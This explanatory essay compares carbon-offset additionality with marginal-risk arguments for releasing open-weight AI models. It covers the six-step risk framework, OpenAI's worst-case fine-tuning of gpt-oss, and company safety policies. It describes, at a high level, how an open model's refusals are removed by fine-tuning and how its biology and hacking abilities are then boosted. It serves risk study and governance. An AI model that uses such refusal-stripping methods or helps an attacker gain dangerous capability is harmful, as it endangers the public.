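# What carbon offset disputes teach about claims that an open-weight AI release adds little risk

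## Additionality and marginal risk: two claims about what would have happened anyway

A carbon offset is a certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. A company or government buys the certificate and counts the tonne against its own emissions. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People defend offsets and open-weight releases with arguments of the same form. Someone selling an offset argues that emissions would have been higher without the project. A developer who publishes a model's weights often argues that the risk of misuse would have been about as high without the release, because similar help is already available or soon will be. Both arguments depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without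 the project or the release, which nobody can observe.

Researchers have checked offset sellers' claims against data for two decades. But papers on offsets and papers on open weights rarely cite each other, so most of the comparison here is inferred from the definitions each field uses and is tentative.

### From project to credit

In an example from Carbon Brief's *In-depth Q&A*, an airline pays to protect a patch of Amazon rainforest and then claims that this cancels out some of its own pollution. Getting from the payment to the claim takes a good deal of paperwork. Governments wrote one detailed set of rules for it, for use in the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), an offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The rules are in *Decision 15/CP.7* (2001) from the UNFCCC, the United Nations climate convention.

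Under those rules, a project developer first writes a design document with a monitoring plan and an estimate of what emissions would be without the project. The developer chooses and hires an accredited auditor, who reviews the document and takes public comments for 30 days. If the document passes, the scheme's executive board registers the project. The developer then runs the project, measures its emissions and submits a monitoring report. An auditor verifies the report and certifies a number of tonnes, and the board tells the registry's administrator to issue that many credits. The registry is the ledger that records who holds each credit. A buyer who counts a credit towards a target retires it so that nobody can use it again.

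The number of credits depends on the baseline, which is the estimate of emissions without the project. UNFCCC's 2001 rules require the developer to draw it up in "a transparent and conservative manner". The developer may start from existing or past emissions, from the emissions of a technology that would make an attractive investment, or from the average emissions of similar recent projects that perform in the top fifth of their category. The baseline may also assume that emissions would have risen above today's level. A baseline that follows a method the board has approved automatically counts as reasonable, regardless of what would really have happened.

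The number of credits then follows from a subtraction:

*credits = baseline emissions − project emissions − leakage*

Leakage is the change in emissions that the project causes outside its boundary, as when loggers who lose access to one forest move to the next valley. A developer can measure project emissions on site, but leakage is harder to trace. No one can measure baseline emissions, because they are the emissions that would have occurred without the project.

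An example with invented figures shows what can go wrong. A landowner sells credits for leaving a forest standing. According to the project document, emissions would be 10,000 tonnes a year without the project. With the project they are 2,000 tonnes, and the scheme deducts another 500 tonnes for logging that moves elsewhere. An airline buys the resulting credits and drops a plan to cut its own emissions by the same amount. The landowner might have cleared the land without the project, or might never have intended to and would have emitted 2,000 tonnes anyway.

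| Tonnes a year | Landowner would have cleared the forest | Landowner would have left it standing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline in the project document | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Measured project emissions | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Deduction for leakage | 500 | 500 |
| Credits issued | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| True emissions without the project | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Real cut, after any real leakage | 7,500 | 0 |
| Change in world emissions once the airline drops its plan | 0 | +7,500 |

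The columns are identical down to the line for credits, which is the last line the paperwork covers. An auditor could visit the forest, count every tree and find nothing wrong. Each tonne of exaggeration in the baseline produces one surplus credit. This is called over-crediting, and it seems to have been common. Zero Carbon Analytics' *Carbon offsets primer* (2025), a critical briefing, cites a review in which less than 16% of the credits studied represented real emissions cuts.

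The bottom line of the table also depends on what the airline would have done without the credits. If it would have flown the same planes anyway, the worthless credits add nothing to the atmosphere, and the harm is false advertising. If it would have cut its own emissions instead, the worthless credits add 7,500 tonnes. The second case is more likely where a law requires the cut and accepts credits in its place.

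The CDM mainly served that kind of buyer. Developed countries with binding Kyoto targets could meet part of those targets with credits from projects in developing countries, and Carbon Brief reports that about half of the credits went to power plants and factories in the European Union's emissions trading system. By November 2025 the scheme had registered 7,830 projects and issued more than 2,457 million credits, according to the decision that wound it down (UNFCCC, 2025). That decision set 30 June 2026 as the last day to request new credits and 31 December 2026 as the last day for transactions in the scheme's registry.

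In the voluntary market, companies buy credits even though they have no legal duty to cut emissions. Many of these credits come from programmes run by non-profits such as Verra. Zero Carbon Analytics puts the market's 2023 volume at 110.8 million tonnes, worth $723 million. The forest in the example would belong in this market, since the CDM's forestry projects all planted trees.

The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism is the successor to the CDM. In February 2026, its supervisory body approved a first batch of credits, for a project that hands out efficient cookstoves in Myanmar. The project had already received a provisional issuance under the CDM. According to UN Climate Change's *UN carbon market approves first‑ever issuance of credits under the Paris Agreement* (2026), the new figure is about 40% lower because officials updated the values and calculated more conservatively. The credits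 for the same project can therefore differ by that much depending on the assumptions. Critics still distrust the new figure. In October 2026, more than 130 civil society groups demanded that the body suspend the credits and called for an independent investigation of the project, according to Global Forest Coalition's *Civil society groups call for suspension of first-ever Article 6.4 carbon credits* (2026).

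### What makes a cut additional

Economists call a cut in emissions additional if it would not have happened without the offset payment, as in Globus-Harris and Karney's *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026). In the UNFCCC's slightly different 2001 wording, a project is additional if emissions fall below those that would have occurred "in the absence of the registered CDM project activity".

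The answer depends on what we imagine removing. Suppose a power company would have built a wind farm anyway, because the site is windy and the price of electricity is good. The wind farm displaces coal, so emissions are lower than they would be without it, but they are the same as they would be without the offset payment. A buyer needs the second comparison to know whether the money achieved anything. The word "registered" suggests that the CDM rules were meant to use that comparison too, but a developer describing a wind farm's benefits can switch between the two comparisons without saying anything false.

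Nearly all credits are open to this doubt. In Carbon Brief's analysis only 3% of credits on the four largest voluntary registries came from taking carbon dioxide out of the air, all of it by planting trees. The rest stand for emissions that somebody avoided or reduced, relative to a baseline. (Planted trees need a baseline as well, because some land would have grown trees unaided.)

Analysts must also choose how far from the project to look. Globus-Harris and Karney distinguish conventional accounting, which credits a project with the emissions it directly displaces, from aggregate accounting, which measures the change in emissions across the whole economy. In their model, a government taxes capital and pays producers of clean energy for offsets. The payments shift relative prices throughout the economy, and for many plausible settings, total emissions fall by less than conventional accounting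 shows. For some settings, total emissions rise even though every project passes the usual test of additionality.

Offset accounting can also understate a project's effect. Under a strict conventional count, wind turbines that would have existed anyway receive no credits. Yet if the price of offsets rises, their operators have a reason to cut maintenance downtime and generate more electricity. The extra output displaces emissions, and the count leaves out that reduction. The difference a project made therefore has no definite value until someone specifies what the comparison includes.

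### Open weights and marginal risk

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model works. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers users' requests from there, so it can watch for abuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up most of that control.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines an open model only by the wide availability of its weights. The developer may keep the training data and code private, and may attach a licence that forbids certain uses. People who mean harm can ignore the licence. Limits on who may download the weights are also weak. The paper cites Meta's LLaMA 1, whose weights spread beyond its approved users in March 2023.

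A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model once people have downloaded them. It can take down its own download page and ask hosting sites to do the same, which stops some new copies, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on through file-sharing networks. The developer also cannot see what anyone does with a copy on a private machine. Companies that rent out computing power specifically for running such models know which models they host, so some monitoring is possible there if they cooperate.

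Releasing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers adjust the weights in training so that the model refuses dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing, until the refusals stop. Kapoor and colleagues add that some closed models have a similar weakness because their developers sell fine-tuning as a service. However, a developer can shut off that service if it finds customers abusing it, but it can't stop people from fine-tuning a model they have already downloaded.

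These properties also bring the benefits for which people want open models. A hospital can run one without sending patient data to an outside company. Researchers can look inside it, and a small firm can build a product on it without depending on a large one. A sensible decision about release sets such benefits against the harm that the release would add, and marginal risk is meant to measure that harm. For Kapoor and colleagues it is the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search; they also offer a six-step framework for assessing it. As a formula:

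*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release*

The baseline here is the risk without the release, and the definition allows more than one baseline. Web search helps far less than a good closed model, so a release can look dangerous compared with web search but harmless compared with the closed model.

Suppose, with invented figures again, that the yearly chance of some kind of serious attack is 3% once the weights are public. One assessor thinks it would have been 1% without the release, and puts the marginal risk at two percentage points. Another thinks attackers could already get nearly the same help elsewhere, and puts the chance without the release at 2.9% and the marginal risk at 0.1 percentage points. They agree about what the model can do, and that the absolute risk, the total from all causes, is 3% after the release. Their estimates of marginal risk differ twentyfold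 only because they disagree about the baseline, which is the chance of an attack without the release.

### How far the two claims correspond

Both fields have good reason to subtract a baseline. Without it, landowners would be paid for trees that were never in danger, and developers would be blamed for attacks that would have gone ahead with another tool. People who dislike a particular answer sometimes attack the subtraction itself, but dropping it would mean crediting a project, or blaming a release, for whatever happened afterwards.

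Both the offset seller and the AI developer gain when the world without their project or release looks worse. The offset formula adds the baseline, so a dirtier baseline means more credits. The formula for marginal risk subtracts it, so a more dangerous baseline means less marginal risk. In both formulas, an error in the baseline changes the result by the same amount. A conservative estimate therefore assumes that things would have gone fairly well without the project or the release.

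Offset sellers have a more direct incentive to distort their claims than AI developers do. Sellers earn money on every extra tonne they claim, while a developer who plays down marginal risk gains something vaguer, such as an easier time with regulators and the public. Some developers would also publish their weights for other reasons even if the risk assessment came out badly.

A bigger difference is that an offset seller claims to have changed a lot, while a developer who argues that a release adds little risk claims to have changed very little. "It would have happened anyway" is therefore the standard charge against an offset but the developer's standard defence. The analogy works better if the offset project is compared to withholding the model rather than releasing it. Withholding is then the act that is supposed to reduce harm, and the developer, like the offset's critic, argues that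 it achieves almost nothing because the harm will occur elsewhere, which in offset terms means that leakage is close to total.

This reversal limits what the offset record can teach about developers. If the lesson were that interventions usually make less difference than people say, it would favour the developer. The narrower lesson that baselines tend to favour whoever sets them counts against the developer. Exaggerated baselines among offset sellers give some reason to expect the same of developers. They cannot show that any given developer is wrong, and some surely are right, just as some forests really were about to be cleared.

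Additionality is also easier to study in aggregate than marginal risk. A credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and conversion factors put other greenhouse gases on the same scale. Researchers can therefore add up tonnes across hundreds of projects, and a mistake about one forest may cancel out in the average. They can't do this for the AI harms that worry people most, such as a biological attack, because these are rare and one of them could outweigh everything else. Ten years without a catastrophe after a release would be consistent with a marginal risk of zero, but also with a small yearly chance of catastrophe. The difference is smaller for more common abuses. Scams and fake sexual images of real people, both among the misuses Kapoor and colleagues survey, happen often enough to count, so an assessor could in principle use methods close to those of offset researchers.

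Mistakes are easier to repair with carbon credits than with open weights. A registry can cancel a bad credit, and a buyer can replace it by paying for a real cut somewhere else, which does the climate about as much good. In practice, repair has been harder than this suggests. Under the UNFCCC's 2001 rules, an issuance of credits became final after 15 days unless a government involved in the project or three board members asked for a review, and the review could consider only fraud, malfeasance or incompetence by the auditor. When the board revised a method, projects already on the register kept the old one until their crediting period ended. Governments chose these limits and could have changed them, whereas the limit on recalling weights is physical. A developer who discovers a year after release that the baseline was wrong can ask hosting sites to stop new downloads but can do nothing about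 the copies people already have.

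## The case that an open release adds little risk

If one developer keeps its model's weights private, someone who wants to misuse AI can usually search the web, trick a closed model into helping, or download another company's weights instead. Withholding the model would then deprive every legitimate user of it and delay the attacker by perhaps an afternoon. People can defend open releases on these grounds even if they think AI is dangerous, as long as they believe that publishing one particular set of weights changes very little about what attackers can do.

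The argument is even stronger where something other than the model's output limits attackers. A phishing email has to get past a spam filter however well it reads. Propaganda needs accounts that people follow and that platforms have not yet shut down. Someone with written instructions for growing a pathogen still needs materials and laboratory skill. In such cases a better model speeds up a step that was already easy, and a government would reduce harm more by guarding the hard steps.

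Kapoor and colleagues turned this reasoning into a method in February 2024, while the US Department of Commerce was required to report to the President on open weights.

### Six steps from a threat to its marginal risk

The method comes from threat modelling in computer security, in which analysts write down who might attack a system, how they would do it and what already stands in their way. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

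1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, the people who might commit it and the resources they have, since a lone hacker and a state work differently.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm occurs without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical ones such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk: what open models add to the existing risk, given those defences.
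5. Judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition, including with tools that they build from open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

The view is persuasive because of the principle in step 4, that assessors should count against an open release only the risk it adds. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with pandemics. Gopal and colleagues had found in 2023 that open language models could give accurate information about viruses capable of causing a pandemic, but the same information was on the internet. Two studies from early 2024, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, found that a language model did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. If regulators blamed open models for the whole danger, they might restrict the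 models without reducing the danger much, while controls on laboratory supplies might reduce it more.

When the alternative is a closed model, the right comparison is likewise with the model as attackers actually find it, including its weak safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe, since users can sometimes get around a closed model's refusals with prompts or remove them by fine-tuning.

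Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to two cases and reached opposite results. In the first, attackers use a model to find security flaws in software. Attackers had automated tools for this long before language models, including fuzzers, which feed a program malformed input until something breaks. Defenders can run the same tools on their own code, and many companies pay outsiders who report flaws. In a small demonstration, ChatGPT and the open model Llama 2 both spotted the flaw in a piece of vulnerable code. A closed provider could in theory watch for such requests, but a security engineer and a criminal would make much the same ones. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully automated the search with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low. They said this judgement depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on better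 models not dramatically shifting the balance towards attackers.

The other case is sexual images of real people, made without their consent. People also made these before open models existed. They had used Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. But users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and others with no expertise could then run the result on a laptop or even a phone. Users could also easily remove the kind of limits that closed image generators could enforce. There were already known victims, and Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence.

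### What seven earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven studies published from 2019 to 2023, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, to see how much of the six-step analysis each contained. Six left out part of the analysis, and four of those offered no evidence on marginal risk.

| Misuse studied | Evidence of marginal risk | A gap that Kapoor and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
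| Personalised phishing emails | None | How well existing email and operating-system filters work |
| Malware | None | Whether web search or closed models give similar help |
| Disinformation | None | The cost of spreading propaganda, as opposed to writing it |
| Biological attack | None | Any comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Direct comparison with closed models and other technology |
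| Sexual images without consent | Partial | Comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Clear | None |

Musser's disinformation study shows how a result can be correct without establishing the marginal risk. Musser calculated how much money a language model saves a propagandist who needs a lot of text. But propagandists also have to maintain fake accounts and evade the platforms' moderators, and Kapoor and colleagues think this probably costs more than writing the text. If writing is a small part of the budget, even a large saving on it might barely change how much propaganda people see.

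Thiel and colleagues, who studied child sexual abuse material, made the kind of assessment that the others had not. Their baseline was that less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and explained why its openness made the images hard to mark or monitor. They also reviewed the available defences and the weaknesses of each. Such an assessment is therefore possible, at least for abuses that leave countable traces.

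Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the other six studies were not necessarily wrong, but did not on their own show that open models increased the risk. That is weaker than finding that the risk is low. A developer who cites the scorecard as proof of safety is mistaking a lack of evidence of harm for evidence that the release is safe.

The scorecard also describes the models of 2024, when Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion XL were typical open releases. Its judgement about software flaws is probably the most outdated. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. The marginal risk could still be small, because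 a closed model reached that level first, but a 2024 paper is no longer good evidence that open models are of little use to hackers.

### What withholding would cost

Any remaining risk has to be weighed against the benefits people would lose without the release. The first benefit Kapoor and colleagues describe is that open models spread the power to decide what a model may say. The developer of a closed model alone sets those rules for all its users, whereas people who build on an open model can set their own. They can also adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect.

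Scientists have more specific reasons to want open models. Companies regularly retire closed models, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used them. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. One group simulating how people behave online had to include toxic speech, which most closed models would suppress. Open models may also make society less fragile. If thousands of applications depend on a single model, one flaw can break all of them at once, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws exposed computers with Intel and ARM-based processors. A wider choice of models, each customised by its users, spreads that risk.

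Defenders also benefit from open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a security team can run an open model on its own machines to look for vulnerabilities or respond to a break-in, without depending on a few outside providers. Testers who simulate attacks can use the same tools that real attackers would. These uses might offset part of the added risk, so Kapoor and colleagues count them in step 5 rather than in a separate list of benefits.

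An open release can have concrete benefits. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger one nearly matched o3, one of the company's best closed models at the time, on a test of realistic health conversations. The larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI suggested that such models could be especially important for health care in poor countries, where cost and privacy often rule out a closed service.

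The size of these benefits is less clear. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the economic benefits are largely undocumented and that some research, such as tracing the source of a model's biases, needs training data as well as weights. Their six steps include no method for weighing benefits against risk, and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Evidence is therefore limited for benefits as well as harms. Advocates of openness demand careful evidence of marginal harm but have little comparable evidence of marginal benefit.

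### OpenAI tests the claim on its own model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the most developed attempt to support a claim of low marginal risk with measurements. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, these researchers at the company tried to find out how dangerous someone could make the model after downloading it. Until then, developers of open models had commonly reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which tells us little about what an attacker could do after removing the refusals.

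OpenAI wanted to know two things. One was whether attackers could fine-tune the model until it reached "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, under the company's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks. The other was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models as a group. Only the latter is a question about marginal risk in the sense of Kapoor and colleagues. The test for High capability uses a fixed threshold, so it would still matter if every other open model were just as dangerous. (The threshold has a counterfactual of its own, however. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful uplift towards making a known biological threat, uplift being how much better people do with the model than with a stated alternative.)

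The researchers imagined an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning, a form of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, which did little damage to its general abilities. They then trained one version to do well on biology tasks using a web browser, and another to solve hacking exercises. They left out a third area in OpenAI's framework, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and that modest extra training would not be enough to reach it.

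For comparison, they chose DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. They also used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. OpenAI had judged o3 below High in both areas.

The biology results, for the version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained to be as dangerous as possible, were as follows.

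| Test | Expert score used as a yardstick | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% | One point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | About 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
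| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | Varies | Similar | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |

The fine-tuned model beat the experts' score on long written answers but scored below them on both protocol tests. Much of its improvement came from no longer refusing. Wallace and colleagues gave their own model, gpt-oss, extra training and a browser, while the three Chinese models had neither in the main tests. This gave gpt-oss an advantage, so the results understate what an attacker could make of the other three. When the researchers compared the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing, another open model scored at or near its level on most tests.

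The exception was the set of unpublished protocols, where even the ordinary gpt-oss scored significantly higher than the other open models. This result deserves some weight because the test comes closer than most to measuring the practical knowledge that a novice lacks. Scientists wrote the questions from procedures they had carried out themselves and that nobody could look up online. Even so, every model, including o3, scored below the experts.

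The baseline changed during the study. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss only with that model and found that gpt-oss had a small lead. After Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model. This strengthened the case that the release would change little, though OpenAI had picked the comparison models itself.

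Wallace and colleagues also tested whether removing dangerous material before training had helped. OpenAI had filtered the training text for hazardous content and roughly halved the amount drawn from several biology datasets. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, after training both to stop refusing. The two did about equally well on biology. Cutting the data had therefore not been an easy way to improve safety, but the researchers found the result somewhat reassuring, because an attacker who put such data back might not gain much quickly either.

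The extra training barely improved the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. After fine-tuning on 264 easier challenges, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the gain was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. The researchers also used five simulated networks in which a model must chain several steps, and without hints every model failed every time.

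Wallace and colleagues found that the original model had never refused the hacking exercises, so removing refusals could not help. The model rarely used the browser, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from a lack of general competence, with the model wasting time on slow commands or giving up on promising ideas too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but doing so against a live system would risk revealing the attack.

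OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High capability even after this training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability of existing open models without significantly advancing the frontier, and OpenAI considered this when it decided to publish. Outside experts had commented on the method beforehand, and METR (2025), one of the reviewers, called the scope of its review intentionally narrow.

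The evidence is good for a claim of this kind, but it is indirect. Wallace and colleagues measured how models score on tests, not how much better a person does with gpt-oss than with Kimi K2 or how likely an attack becomes. They acknowledge that most of the tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, that some results are uncertain by several percentage points, and that a model could also add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune. A real attacker might also have found better training data or built better tools around the model. The main comparison holds despite these weaknesses, because gpt-oss would have to be far more capable than its scores indicate to differ much from the other open models. The weaknesses matter more for the finding that gpt-oss stayed below High, which could change if the tests underestimated the model even modestly.

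The comparison with o3 is already out of date. In 2025, a model that did no better than o3 was also below OpenAI's threshold for High capability, so a single comparison supported both of OpenAI's conclusions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that they outscored every expert on its question-and-answer biology tests. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a version with further training in biology, met the High threshold. An open model released today could trail the best closed models by a wide margin and still be above that threshold, so low marginal risk relative to closed models no longer implies low absolute risk.

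### Precautions scaled to the closed frontier

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 shows how defenders of open release have adapted the argument. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, produced it jointly with Z.ai, whose GLM models are among the strongest with open weights. Tse and colleagues adopt Kapoor and colleagues' central point that a model adds minimal risk if it provides only what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. They then use the comparison between the model and what is already available to decide how much care a release needs.

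| Release compared with the best closed models | Precautions |
|---|---|
| More capable | The most intensive testing before release, an audit by a third party and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About equal | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below | Simplified tests and self-governance by industry and the open-model community |

This approach is practical because thorough testing is expensive, and demanding it for every small model that a university puts online would be wasteful. It also places the heaviest duties on developers whose releases go beyond anything already available, since they could least plausibly claim that attackers already had an equivalent.

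The scale has a weakness when the frontier itself is dangerous, because a model can be well below the best closed systems and still seriously help an attacker. Tse and colleagues put no figure on "well below", but they combine the comparison with limits that do not depend on other models. They say developers should test what attackers could do by fine-tuning the weights, much as OpenAI did, and sort the release into one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even from maliciously modified copies, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict the release or make it gradual. If a model crosses a red line, for instance in its ability to help with biological threats, the developer should suspend the release, whatever other companies have already published.

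Tse and colleagues also set these limits lower for open models than for closed ones. The provider of a closed model keeps control of it after release, so it can safely offer some capabilities that would be too dangerous in a model that anyone can modify. The right limit also depends partly on society's defences. For example, a model might be acceptable only if suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA.

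Developers can also choose a middle course between publishing the weights and keeping them private, such as releasing a model in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing dual-use risks, meaning that the same abilities could be used for harm as well as good. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then opened access more widely through its own servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A staged release gives defenders a head start and lets the developer stop if early users find something alarming. It also lets the developer check its estimate of the added risk against some real use before publishing the weights, which can't be undone.

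Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the release-day comparison whenever they materially change a model's training data, its tools or the way they release it. They point out that DeepSeek-R1's stronger reasoning made misuse more practical once someone had got past its safeguards, and that further fine-tuning could weaken those safeguards. They also concede that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with the alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues had made the same complaint more than two years earlier.

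Tse and colleagues' largest concession is that small increases in risk can compound over many releases into a substantial one, even though each release looked acceptable when its developer made the comparison. Wallace and colleagues had similarly warned about gpt-oss that a series of open releases could move the frontier to High capability or beyond without any single large step, so developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the threshold for release, but they do not make anyone responsible for adding up the increases across companies.

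## The case against judging each release on its own

Tse and colleagues treat the build-up of small risks as a caveat to an argument they otherwise accept, but other researchers think it undermines the argument. If developers measure each new model against whatever is already on the market, every release can raise the baseline for the next one. Each developer can then correctly show that its model adds little risk, while the total risk keeps rising.

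### Two baselines

Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines against which a developer might compare a new model. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the developers did not consistently specify which baseline they were using. When a company reports that a model adds no significant risk, readers may therefore be unable to tell whether the model is harmless or just no worse than existing models.

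OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much the estimate of added risk depends on the baseline. Once the company added newer rivals to the comparison, gpt-oss seemed to add less risk, although the model had not changed. A comparison with 2023 technology would have given the same result both times.

A post-AI baseline also leaves open which models to count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that it could include the company's own earlier models or only those of competitors, and perhaps even models that competitors have yet to release. If a company may count its own earlier models, it can raise its baseline by releasing a model.

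A pre-AI baseline takes more work but is feasible. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), analysts break an attack into steps and use historical frequencies, past incidents and specialists' advice to estimate each step for attackers without a language model. They then repeat the estimates for attackers with one, and the difference is the marginal risk. The method fits less well when the danger is that people lose control of an AI system, because that harm cannot occur without AI and so there is no baseline to subtract.

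### How small increases add up

Suppose regulators block any release that raises the total risk by more than 10%, and each new model raises it by 5%. Every release passes. But the increases compound:

*total risk after n releases = starting risk × 1.05ⁿ*

| Release | Rise over the market just before it (post-AI baseline) | Rise over the world before the first release (pre-AI baseline) |
|---|---|---|
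| 1st | 5% | 5% |
| 2nd | 5% | 10.25% |
| 5th | 5% | 28% |
| 10th | 5% | 63% |

The same 10% limit would have blocked the second release if risk were measured against a pre-AI baseline. With a post-AI baseline, it never blocks releases this small, however many there are, yet it would block a single model that raised the risk by 63%. Developers can therefore stay within such a limit by taking smaller steps more often, and the total increase in risk is the same whether one company makes ten releases or ten companies make one each.

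How much a 63% rise matters depends on the starting risk. Ten releases would raise a 0.01% yearly chance of some kind of serious attack to about 0.016%, but they would raise a 1% chance to 1.63%. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

The example also assumes that every release adds 5%. If attackers use the best model they can get, even a hundred more models of the same quality would add almost nothing. Defences may also improve in the meantime. Accumulation is a problem when each release is slightly more capable than the best model already available, or makes misuse a little cheaper or easier. gpt-oss may have been such a release, since it outperformed other open models on unpublished lab protocols.

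Steps of this size are hard to detect. Some of OpenAI's results for gpt-oss were uncertain by several percentage points, so a developer who finds no significant difference from models released a few months earlier could miss a real increase. Ten such increases together would be easier to detect, but only if developers compare new models with the original starting point.

Open weights make the problem worse because nobody can recall them. A post-AI baseline that includes them can't easily come down again, and later developers can go on citing them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily make risk grow exponentially, and argues that open releases in particular must not depend on a comparison with the previous one.

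### What company policies allow

Several large developers have written comparisons with other models into their safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that describe the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company would then apply. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. At least six of the frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

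| Company and date of policy | Wording in October 2025 | What the comparison can affect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without "comparable" ones | Safeguards on a dangerous model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without "equivalent" measures | Safeguards on a dangerous model |
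| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | May adjust security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | How well the company secures a model |
| Meta, February 2025 | Sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whether a model counts as dangerous |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Considers the "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models | Whether a model counts as dangerous |
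| Amazon, February 2025 | Asks whether a model gives "material 'uplift'" beyond public research or existing tools such as web search | Whether a model counts as dangerous |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other developer has created the danger, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly admit what it is doing. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism when it appeared.

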